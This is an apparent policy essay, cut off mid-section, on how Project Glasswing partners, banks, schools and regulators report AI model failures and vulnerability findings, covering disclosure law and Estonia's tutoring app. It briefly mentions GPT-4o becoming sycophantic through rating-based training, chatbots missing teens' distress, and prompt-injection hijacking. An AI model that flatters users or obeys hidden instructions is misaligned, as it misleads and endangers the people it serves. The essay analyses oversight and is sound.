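On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company decided not to release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch organisations, including Anthropic. Most make software, chips or security products, and JPMorganChase was the only bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic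 did not name them, but it later referred to "one of our Glasswing partner banks", which suggests there was more than one.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Split equally among fifty partners, that would be up to $2 million each, whereas OpenAI's free-token offer is worth less than $8,000 a year. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In return for the credits, partners were to use the model for defence, on their own systems and on open-source software, and to share information with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

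The partners were looking almost entirely for vulnerabilities in ordinary software, not flaws in Claude. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old weakness in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. OpenBSD's maintainers needed to know about that weakness, while Anthropic needed to know things such as how often the model missed a weakness, invented one or called a trivial bug critical.

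Partners did tell Anthropic something about how the model performed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, used the model to find 2,000 bugs and judged its false alarm rate to be better than human testers'. Partners also helped write custom instructions for the model, and Anthropic now offers those instructions to other customers' security teams. But a bank that reported only the holes in its own payment system would teach Anthropic much more about the bank than about Claude.

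### The confidentiality dispute

In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected to the programme's secrecy in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) reprints the letter. As he understood it, partners had signed a non-disclosure agreement that barred them from telling other organisations anything about the critical vulnerabilities they found. He asked Anthropic to nullify that restriction. He wrote that a large hospital with access to Mythos should be able to tell smaller hospitals with similar software about the vulnerabilities the model had found. He also wanted OpenAI to guarantee the same freedom in its own restricted programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

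Anthropic replied that there had never been "a specific Glasswing NDA", Reuters reported in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026). The company said its partners had asked for confidentiality before they shared sensitive findings, partly because they feared that attackers would target them, and that it had written protections into the agreements under which it supplied the model. Gottheimer's and Anthropic's descriptions could both be accurate, since a bank might ask for a clause to protect its own secrets and then discover that the clause also stops it from warning anyone else. Neither Gottheimer's letter nor Anthropic's statement quotes the agreements, so outsiders can't tell how much they barred.

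In the week before May 18, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their membership and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. They could share with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media or the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms. Gottheimer's office presented this as a response to his letter. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* notes that Anthropic had told partners some days before the letter became public, though Gottheimer may have sent it earlier.

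### What a small bank could do with a warning

Small banks rely unusually heavily on other companies' software. Most buy their core system, which keeps the accounts and processes payments, from one of a few suppliers. The three largest, FIS, Fiserv and Jack Henry, together served more than 70% of banks in a 2022 survey, according to the Kansas City Fed. One weakness in a core system could expose hundreds of banks, and few of them would have had either the source code or the model needed to find it.

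JPMorganChase might not find the flaws that affect a small bank, because a bank of its size writes much of its own software, and flaws in that software may exist nowhere else. Its findings would help a small bank most when they concerned something both banks used, such as an operating system, a firewall or an open-source library. Even then, the small bank usually couldn't repair the code itself, but it could disconnect the product, watch for attacks and quickly install the supplier's patch once there was one.

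For many small banks, the software suppliers in Glasswing probably mattered more than JPMorganChase. In American Banker's *'Knock on wood'*, Chabria, of the advisory firm ThoughtLinks, advised banks outside the programme to make sure that their cloud and security suppliers could send them early alerts as well as patches. ICBA, the community banks' trade association, took those banks' concerns directly to Glasswing members. Anthropic's new terms allowed the members to help but did not require them to.

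### Early and late warnings

Partners who may share a vulnerability still have to decide when to do so. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker first and the public later. Anthropic's policy is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner.

AI has strengthened the case for keeping details private until then. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed weaknesses in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. When Glasswing launched, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched, according to a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta. A detailed list of them would have been very useful to criminals.

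Sharing the list only with trusted banks would reduce the danger, as long as there were few of them. If each bank independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak is 2% for 20 banks but 98% for 4,000, roughly the number of banks in the United States.

But attackers may find the weakness on their own while the banks wait. If they have a 0.5% chance of finding it each day, they have a 36% chance over 90 days. Nobody knows the true rate, but Anthropic's model was not the only one with some of the necessary skill. The security firm Aisle tested small, cheap open models on the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased, and the models "recovered much of the same analysis", according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*. Analysing a known weakness is much easier than searching an operating system for a new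 one, so this result probably exaggerates how quickly attackers could catch up. Still, it suggests that keeping a weakness secret delays attackers for less time than it used to.

Secrecy also affects banks unequally. An opinion piece in American Banker argued that the financial system becomes more fragile if only the largest institutions get the defensive benefits of such models while every institution faces the risks.

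When to share news of a vulnerability should probably depend on what the recipients can do about it. The software's maker should hear immediately. If banks that use the software can block an attack by switching off one feature, a brief private warning to them is worth some risk of a leak. If only a patch would help, an early warning gives them little to act on and might give an attacker a clue. Anthropic was right to relax its terms, because a ban on all sharing would prevent even the useful warnings, but partners still had good reason to keep most technical details private for weeks.

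### What happened to the findings

Anthropic at first delayed giving more organisations access at the White House's request, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026). On June 2, after working with the US government, it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations rely on, and that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. A community bank would rarely meet that standard. In August, Anthropic also began letting business customers scan their own code with a newer model, Mythos 5, without using the model directly, SecurityWeek reported. In October, it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme to which security teams can apply.

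By late May, partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Companies that controlled their own code could fix such vulnerabilities quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. It released the fixed version two weeks after Glasswing's launch.

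Open-source software took much longer. Anthropic scans it and reports what it finds to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. A post on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserves the May figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
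| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported vulnerabilities patched | 6% | 12% |

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security firm, has published several critical reviews of these results. In his November review of Anthropic's ledger, which has an entry for each finding, he counted 217 findings marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic had yet to report another 193 and had withdrawn 419, and 1,654 were duplicates.

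The ledger and the dashboard almost agree on how many vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported, but the dashboard shows nearly three times as many fixes. Part of the difference may be a delay in updating the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry's project and other details stay hidden until the disclosure period ends, so a bug could have a patch for weeks while its entry still reads "disclosed". The widening gap between the two counts is consistent with such a delay. Garrity's earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. By November the ledger's count had risen by only 15, while the dashboard's had risen by 208. Garrity wondered whether Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and not reviewed it enough.

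Even the higher figure, 629, is a small share of the vulnerabilities reported. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: it was still early in the 90-day period, some maintainers fixed bugs without announcing it, and the reports went into a security system that was already overloaded. Several maintainers had told Anthropic they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down.

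The first reason no longer applies to the early reports, because all the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported by May 22 passed the 90-day mark in August. Even if every one of the 629 patches fixed one of those vulnerabilities, maintainers had fixed only about 39% of them by November. That maximum could be somewhat higher because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals.

In October, Anthropic put more emphasis on its own capacity. It had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, but people had checked only about 6,000 of them. By November 2, less than four weeks later, the models had found roughly 9,000 more, for a total of 37,966, while people had checked about 400 more, for a total of 6,376. Anthropic has shortened its queue by giving maintainers more of the work. It now sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, and it has released a scanner that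 lets maintainers search for vulnerabilities and sort the results themselves.

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, the project that had closed its bug bounty in January because of unreliable reports. He received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by November 6, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but low-severity. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings checked by outside security firms were valid. That figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers decline to fix, and it may not hold for unchecked reports.

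Garrity found something similar when he compared severity ratings. Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. These comparisons may be the most useful feedback on the model that the programme has produced, because Anthropic could use them to teach Claude which bugs matter. Anthropic got them from maintainers who were just working through the bug reports they had received.

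Garrity also objected that attackers were exploiting almost none of the published vulnerabilities. That could mean the vulnerabilities were unimportant, but it is also the intended result of a defensive programme.

### Fraud, bad advice and credit errors

Mythos Preview helped one Glasswing bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer. Someone had broken into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. A software patch would not have prevented this, because the fraudster was deceiving people.

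In early 2026, a group of banks and regulators backed by the US Treasury published guidance on AI risks. ExecutiveGov's *Treasury Completes AI Cybersecurity Initiative* describes it as practical advice, especially for small and mid-sized institutions, rather than new rules. One document covers AI-enhanced fraud. Another describes ten tactics for defeating identity checks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026). Such guidance helps banks plan their defences, but a bank that discovers a new tactic needs a faster way to tell others.

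AI can also harm a bank's customers when nobody is attacking. Suppose one bank's chatbot tells a customer she can cancel a transfer that is final, and another bank's model summarises loan applications but sometimes leaves out income from a second job. Other banks that use the same models may have the same problems, but channels for fighting crime or cyberattacks would not normally cover either mistake. The banks could recreate the mistakes with invented customers and send those examples to the lab, as the hospital did with its invented patient.

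Lawyers might hesitate over the loan summaries. US fair-lending law gives banks a limited privilege for some tests they run to check their own compliance, such as tests with invented applicants who differ only in their names. A bank can lose this privilege by making the results public. It could also create evidence against itself by describing in writing how its model treated real applicants unfairly.

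### A cloned voice under section 314(b)

Banks have more freedom to share information about fraud. Suppose a regional bank lets customers identify themselves by voice over the phone. In one week, its software accepts six callers using AI copies of customers' voices. Each caller pauses about two seconds before answering, changes the phone number on the account, and orders a transfer the next day. All the money goes to two accounts at another bank.

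Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, lets financial institutions share information with one another about people and transactions they suspect may be linked to money laundering or terrorism. Participation is voluntary. Before sharing, each institution must register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, and check that the other institution has too. It must keep the information secure and use it only for limited purposes, such as reporting suspicious activity or deciding whether to keep an account open. The law protects institutions that meet these conditions from being sued for sharing.

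The cloned-voice fraud fits this provision because moving its proceeds can be money laundering. Under FinCEN's guidance, a bank does not need proof to share information, and it can also share information about attempted transactions. The regional bank could therefore give the other bank the names on the two accounts, the amounts and the callers' phone numbers. The other bank might then freeze the money or find more victims.

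The lab can't join this exchange because a company that trains AI models is not a financial institution under the law. But the bank doesn't need section 314(b) to tell the lab about the two-second pause, the new phone number and the next-day transfer, since none of those details identifies a customer. The provision mainly helps banks trace money and people, while a lab would care more about how the trick works.

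Section 314(b) would not cover the chatbot's bad advice or the incomplete loan summaries, because neither involves suspected laundering or terrorism.

### What the bank must keep secret

Banks must generally file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN when they suspect a crime involving $5,000 or more. They may not disclose the report or anything that would reveal whether it exists, and deliberate disclosure can be a crime. The law does not forbid them to share the underlying facts, so the regional bank can say that six callers used cloned voices, but not that it has filed six reports about them. If the lab asks whether the bank has reported the fraud to the authorities, the bank should decline to answer, because even a "no" would reveal something about its filings. An analyst who writes up the pattern would do well to work from the call logs rather than the reports.

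Information from a bank's supervisors is also confidential. If a government examiner had already told the bank to replace the voice check, that criticism would belong to the agency, and the bank generally couldn't pass it on without the agency's permission. The bank's own logs don't become confidential just because an examiner has read them, so the bank may tell others that the check accepted six cloned voices, but not that an examiner had told it to replace the check.

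The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main US law on financial privacy, usually requires banks to give customers notice and a chance to object before sharing their personal information with unrelated companies. The law makes an exception for preventing fraud, which could cover sending a recording of a cloned voice to a lab that was trying to identify the tool behind it. The lab could use the recording only for that purpose, not to train a general voice model. A more cautious bank could instead send a clone of an employee's voice, made with the employee's consent.

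| What the bank knows | Another bank registered under 314(b) | A lab |
|---|---|---|
| The pause, the new number and the next-day transfer | Yes | Yes |
| Names and accounts of the suspected fraudsters | Yes | Only where privacy law allows, and without 314(b) protection |
| A recording of a cloned voice | Yes, to investigate the fraud | Probably, to prevent fraud but not for general training |
| Whether it filed a suspicious activity report | Only to prepare a joint report | No |
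| The examiner's criticism | Not without the agency's permission | Not without the agency's permission |

The information a lab could use most easily is also the easiest to share legally. But the bank's contracts may contain other restrictions, and its staff may not want to tell outsiders how to fool the bank's voice check before replacing it.

### FS-ISAC

A bank that wants to warn the rest of the industry would usually go to FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information sharing and analysis center, where member firms exchange warnings about threats. Members can label a warning to limit how far others may pass it on. If the regional bank posted its description of the cloned voices, other banks could start calling customers back on their old phone numbers before approving a transfer.

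FS-ISAC's *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* draws on lessons from members with access to frontier models and is also available to firms without access. Its recommendations include patching internet-connected systems first, cutting the time for fixing vulnerabilities to hours or days, and keeping an AI model separate from the authority to act. For instance, a model that answers the phone should not be able to change a customer's number without a check by other software.

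This advice partly makes up for Glasswing's limited membership, because a small bank can learn from JPMorganChase's experience without learning its secrets. The advisory asks members to report AI-enabled attack techniques through FS-ISAC and to work with their suppliers on vulnerabilities. It doesn't describe how to report a model's failures to the lab that made it. A lab could perhaps receive these reports as a supplier, since FS-ISAC already has a programme for critical technology providers, which Google Cloud joined in 2022. For other labs, the simplest solution might be for the bank to label the general pattern as suitable for wider sharing and email it to them directly.

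### Live testing in the UK

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can see some problems before a product reaches all of a bank's customers. In 2025 it set up AI Live Testing, in which firms that are nearly ready to launch an AI system try it under real conditions. They get support from FCA staff and from Advai, a British company that tests AI. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander.

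A bank could use the scheme to try a new voice check on a few thousand callers. It could also test the check with cloned voices, made with employees' consent, and show the FCA how many of them passed. The FCA might then ask better questions of the next bank with a similar system, or publish a general warning. British law usually prevents the FCA from sharing a firm's confidential information without consent, but it can publish a summary from which readers can't identify the firm.

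As in Singapore's trial, these tests examine the whole application, and the lab that supplied the model does not automatically take part. The lab would learn of a failure only if the bank reported it or allowed the FCA to do so.

In the better-publicised exchanges between labs and supervisors in 2026, information went from the labs to the supervisors. At the request of Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, on the weaknesses that Mythos had found. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, examines how supervisors are responding to models that make sophisticated attacks cheaper but also help defenders find vulnerabilities faster. On May 15, the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury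 told financial firms to take "active steps" against such attacks but imposed no new rules.

In the cloned-voice case, the regional bank would also have to work out which lab to tell. If its phone system runs on a lab's model, it can send that lab the pattern. But the bank may never learn what software the fraudsters used to copy the voices. If they ran an open model on their own computer, its developer would have no account to close and no way to change their copy.

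## Education: what schools and teachers can report

A school may not find out that an AI system has failed until pupils sit an exam, whereas a hospital or a bank often finds out within days, because a patient reacts to a drug or money disappears. A pupil who gets a finished essay from a chatbot is usually pleased with it, so a lab that looks only at its own data would have little reason to think anything had gone wrong.

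### Four failures a school can notice

When a chatbot does a pupil's homework, the lab's log contains a clear question, a correct answer and perhaps a thumbs-up. The teacher discovers the problem when the pupil can't solve a similar exercise on paper. Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia asked 231 students on a programming course how often they used AI and for what, and compared the replies with the students' results. Those who used it more tended to do worse, according to Research in Estonia (2025). Struggling students may ask for more help, so the survey doesn't show that using AI caused the worse results. But a lab couldn't have made even this comparison without the students' marks.

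Pupils are also badly placed to catch confident errors, because they ask about things they don't know. *Artificial Intelligence in Secondary Education* (2026) describes a lesson in which students had GPT-4o write and then answer a five-question quiz on a subject they found difficult, to show them that the model can be wrong. Five questions are far too few to estimate an error rate. A pupil who believes a wrong answer won't complain to the lab. A teacher might see the same wrong formula in eight pieces of homework and trace it to the chatbot, although the pupils may have copied from one another.

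Unfair grading is hard for either an AI lab or a single teacher to detect. The lab may have the essay and the mark, but it usually doesn't know the pupil's background or what mark a teacher would have given. Suppose an AI grader gives pupils who speak another language at home 0.3 marks too few, and marks vary between pupils with a standard deviation of 3. Measuring the gap with a standard error of 0.15, half the size of the bias, takes 800 pupils per group, so it requires data from a school district rather than a classroom. Swapping the names on identical essays requires a much smaller sample, but it would miss bias caused by how these pupils write. To detect that bias, the district would need teachers to mark a sample of essays without knowing who wrote them.

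A lab can see what a pupil tells its chatbot, but if its filters miss the signs of distress, only the school or family may learn what happened next. Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for children, spent four months testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with a Stanford mental health laboratory. It concluded that all four consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions in teenagers. The chatbots handled direct, one-off questions appropriately but became less reliable in longer conversations, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *AI chatbots fail teen mental health tests*. Some of the companies replied that the tests predated important safety updates.

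### Study mode and the teachers' academy

OpenAI consulted educators about the homework problem when it built study mode, a ChatGPT setting launched in July 2025 that asks guiding questions and gives hints. Teachers, scientists and experts in pedagogy helped write its instructions, and The EDU Ledger reports that OpenAI consulted experts from more than 40 institutions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company put these behaviours in written instructions, and did not yet train them into the model, so that it could change them quickly in response to students, and it accepted that this would lead to some inconsistency and mistakes.

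The announcement quotes three college students who tried study mode early, and all their comments are favourable. Teachers clearly influenced the product, but the announcement doesn't include their criticisms or the suggestions OpenAI turned down, so teachers elsewhere can't learn from it what weaknesses those teachers found.

OpenAI later ran a randomised study with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group studied with Google and YouTube, without AI summaries, and two others got different versions of study mode, in sessions of about 40 minutes. According to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, where technical problems had cut into study time, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. These are early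 results. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, which is probably the comparison teachers would most want, so the microeconomics gain may have come from having an AI to explain things, whether or not it asked questions first.

The National Academy for AI Instruction could be a larger channel for teachers' feedback. Education International reported that teachers there would design tools together and "offer feedback to developers". The American Federation of Teachers, a union, runs the academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI pledged $10 million of that, including $2 million in engineering support, computing and other in-kind help. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years, so the funding comes to less than $60 per teacher.

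On March 18, 2026, about 50 teachers met in New York to learn to build AI agents, Education Week (2026) reported. One science teacher wanted a tool that would check his lessons for gaps and confusing wording. The labs could learn a lot from sessions like this about what teachers want. But the academy does not appear to have published any list of failures teachers reported or changes the companies made as a result.

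### Estonia's app that asks too many questions

Estonia has been more open about complaints. Its AI Leap programme, which the state and private donors fund equally, offers upper secondary students a learning app called ITI. OpenAI and University of Tartu researchers built it on ChatGPT. A student who asks for an essay about Greek gods first has to explain what the essay is for. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for a good tutor, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes. According to Apolitical, the programme keeps testing the app against these criteria and adjusts it where it falls short.

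About 900 students tried the app in late 2025 and liked being asked questions. The response was less positive after the national release in January 2026. Ivo Visak, the programme's head, reported in *Enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru*, a column on the first year, that about 12,500 students had opened accounts and between 4,000 and 5,700 had used the app each month that spring. Students rated it 3.07 out of 5 on average, and their most common complaint was that it asked too many questions. A journalist had the same experience in ERR News' *AI Leap project lead*, when the app responded to a question about the writer Eduard Vilde's pseudonyms by asking why the journalist wanted to know.

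Visak agreed that the app should sometimes just answer, and promised to adjust it. ERR's *TI-hüpe jõuab algaval õppeaastal kutsekoolidesse* reported that in August he said it should ask vocational students fewer questions and show them more. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* reported that in November he was still waiting for changes based on research. By then about 3,200 students were using the app each week, roughly one in six of those with a licence, and some told the news site Delfi that they preferred ordinary ChatGPT because it was faster.

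The delay is annoying for students but may be sensible. Jaan Aru, who leads the research on the app's effects, told the same November meeting that step-by-step guidance supports learning better, although students may not prefer it. If the programme tuned ITI to raise its rating, it could end up with ordinary ChatGPT, much as OpenAI made GPT-4o sycophantic by training it partly on users' ratings. Aru's study includes more than 9,000 students, and its first substantial results, due at the end of 2026, should be a much better guide to the app's effects than the ratings.

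AI Leap also would allow the app in schools only if it could recognise warning signs and direct students to Estonian services. In *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Visak told Thian that students tend to use AI tools like diaries, mixing schoolwork with personal matters. A chatbot that tells them to call 911 is little use in Estonia, where the emergency number is 112.

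In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its education product reached over 20,000 students in Estonia, and it promised to publish the research findings. Only 7,700 students had activated accounts by March, so the larger figure apparently includes everyone who was offered an account.

Little of this feedback helps a school in Texas, because the adjustments are in ITI's instructions, not the underlying model. The programme also bars training on students' conversations. Estonian law treats those conversations as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the student's consent. OpenAI's agreement with the programme expires in February 2027, and ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform* reports that AI Leap is looking for a provider to continue the work. If another company wins the tender, AI Leap can use the 19 criteria with the new provider, but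 OpenAI would lose an unusually close view of how its model behaves in classrooms.

### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

An outside tester can avoid the privacy problem by using fictional pupils. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and learning features for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT in the weeks before the launch and ran the same prompts again afterwards, more than 4,000 in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

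The researchers wrote 390 mental health prompts, and three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* gives the results for those prompts.

| What the answer included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A hotline number | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
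| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

If the testers ran each prompt once on each version, and the answers were independent, the standard error of the fall in hotline numbers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.33 \times 0.67 + 0.23 \times 0.77}{201}} \approx 0.045.$$

The true fall could then be anywhere from about 1 to 19 percentage points. It is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

OpenAI responded that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the period, as Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids*. Both claims could be true, because the number of hotline messages could rise if more teenagers in distress used ChatGPT, even if it referred a smaller share of them. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how often ChatGPT gave a referral when one was needed, but someone would first have to judge which conversations needed one,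 as the psychiatrists did.

The dispute over alerts to parents should be easier to resolve. Testers used more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's to write about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that much of the testing happened before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. But a feature can be live while a particular account is still linking. Records of when each account finished linking and when each message was sent would settle the question. In November OpenAI was still telling Marketplace that the tests "may have" ended too early (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment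 finds*, 2026). If they did, parents still need to know that the alerts don't work for the first few hours.

The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users* describes a test in which researchers sent 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. They hinted that they were young by mentioning homework and puberty, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI says its system can take up to two weeks to estimate someone's age, so a one-week test can't show that it would never have switched them, though two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to have weaker protections.

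The two sides disagree about how the product should handle homework. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in study mode, but a pupil can leave it by deleting the "@study" prefix. There is also a newer "Show me the answer" button. OpenAI told Fried that the way out of study mode was intentional and that it had consulted education experts and teenagers. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, whose praise for study mode appeared in OpenAI's 2025 announcement, told Engadget that a private tutor who offered to do a pupil's homework would be fired. A flaw report can't settle this disagreement, but schools could help by comparing the exam results of pupils who often use the button with those of similar pupils who don't.

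The OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute. The institute says it has complete editorial independence, and the harsh rating makes that easier to believe.

### What US law lets a school send

Schools that receive federal education money must follow FERPA, the main US law on student records. They generally need a parent's written consent before disclosing identifiable information from a student's records. The right to consent passes to the student at 18 or on entering college.

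A school can share records without consent if the recipient counts as a "school official". A company can qualify if it does a job the school would otherwise give to its own staff, has a legitimate educational interest in the records, and uses and keeps them under the school's direct control. A lab that supplies a tutoring app under a suitable contract could meet these conditions, but a lab whose free chatbot pupils use at home would not, because the school has no control over it.

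Even then, the company may use the records only for the purpose it received them for, and it generally can't pass them on. The maker of a tutoring app could investigate why the app upset a pupil, but it would normally need the school's authorization to send the conversation to the lab that developed the model.

FERPA exempts de-identified records. The school must remove identifying details and reasonably conclude that nobody could identify the pupil by combining the record with its earlier releases and other available information. The test is whether a reasonable person in the school community, with no personal knowledge of the events, could identify the pupil. In a school of 90 pupils, this can rule out details that would be harmless in a city.

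COPPA, a separate law, covers children under 13. Online services that are aimed at these children, or that know a user is under 13, must get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf, but only for educational purposes. When it revised its rules in 2025, it said that disclosing a child's data to another company to train AI requires separate parental consent. A primary school that approves a reading app therefore shouldn't assume it can also approve sending records of the children's mistakes to a lab for training. Many states also have their own student privacy laws.

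### A conversation a teacher wants to report

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot for help with an essay on *Hamlet*. Between two questions about the essay, she writes that she has stopped eating lunch and wouldn't mind not waking up. The chatbot says it is sorry to hear that and suggests a better opening paragraph. She shows the conversation to her English teacher, who wants the lab to see it.

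The teacher should put the pupil first and take the conversation to the school counsellor immediately. In an emergency, FERPA lets the school give information to people who need it to protect her health or safety, such as a doctor or a crisis team. This exception does not cover a lab that wants the information to improve its model.

The school's options depend on whose account she used. If the school provided the account under a contract that makes the lab a school official, it can ask the lab to investigate the conversation as part of the service. If she used her own account, the school's copy of the conversation probably becomes part of her records, so the school needs a parent's written consent to send it to the lab. Her parents can send it themselves, since FERPA doesn't bind families, but they may have more urgent things to do.

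Deleting her name might not be enough, because people at the school could still identify her if they knew which class was reading *Hamlet* and who had stopped coming to lunch. The counsellor could instead invent a conversation, as the pharmacist invented a patient, and keep only the likely cause of the failure, an indirect remark in the middle of a request for help with schoolwork.

Someone then has to run the invented conversation several times on a test account registered as a teenager's. It shouldn't be a pupil's account or one linked to a real parent, because the messages could set off an alert. The school can report how often the chatbot failed to recommend help, the type of account used, and the counsellor's view of what a good answer would include. A school without the staff for this could give the conversation to a group such as Common Sense Media.

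### Why nobody keeps count

No education body appears to collect reports of AI failures systematically. AI Leap collects feedback on its own app. In the United States, the nonprofit K12 Security Information eXchange passes warnings between school districts, but these are about cyberattacks.

Small budgets are part of the reason. A teacher who spends an evening reproducing a chatbot's mistake is doing unpaid work for a lab. Lack of money is a weaker explanation for ministries and unions. Estonia's pilot year had a budget of €4 million, about €160 per student and teacher covered, and a shared reporting form would have cost a tiny fraction of that. Paying people to read and check the reports would cost more, though probably still much less than the licences and training.

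Schools also have no general duty to report a bad answer from an AI tutor, whereas an American hospital must report a death that a medical device may have caused. In Estonia, the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics published an analysis of 12 risks in the national programme. One was that schools may have limited means and control to meet their legal obligations and protect students' rights. Margit Sutrop, who led the work, wrote in *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom* that for some risks the parties had yet to agree who should do what. A duty to report would at least settle who must report bad answers.

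Incident reporting would not do much about poor tutoring, because a pupil's failure to learn algebra can't be traced to a particular day. By the time the exam results arrive, the lab may have replaced the model twice. Trials like Estonia's are a better way to detect that kind of harm. A wrong formula or a bad response to a pupil's confession is visible the same day, so a union or ministry could start by collecting such cases, with invented pupils in place of real ones.

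## Gold Eagle and the US law that protects shared cyber information

The K12 Security Information eXchange, for school districts, and FS-ISAC, for banks, are information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). A member that spots an attack sends its ISAC the technical details, such as the address the attack came from. The ISAC's analysts compare the details with other members' reports, usually remove the member's name, and send all members a warning with advice on what to do first. ISACs also swap warnings with one another and with the government.

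### An ISAC for AI

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across all critical sectors. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would probably help AI companies exchange information and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about, for example, new phishing methods or vulnerabilities in AI models.

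IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own ISAC, objected. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing has no ISAC of its own. Existing ISACs already discuss AI threats, pass warnings between sectors and know how an attack would affect their members. The government can already share any intelligence it has about AI threats.

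IT-ISAC has an interest in avoiding a rival, but its argument is convincing for attacks that use AI, though less so for flaws in the models themselves. If a hidden instruction can hijack the same model at a bank, a hospital and a school, the warning has to reach all three sectors and the lab. An existing ISAC could handle that, but somebody would have to give it the job and persuade the labs to take part.

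In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said a draft memo on the AI-ISAC was circulating among government agencies, but he gave no timeline. He wanted to get the design right so that companies would not later set up "a separate, parallel group". The administration does not appear to have launched the AI-ISAC since then, but it did launch Gold Eagle, which has a narrower purpose.

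### How Gold Eagle handles a report

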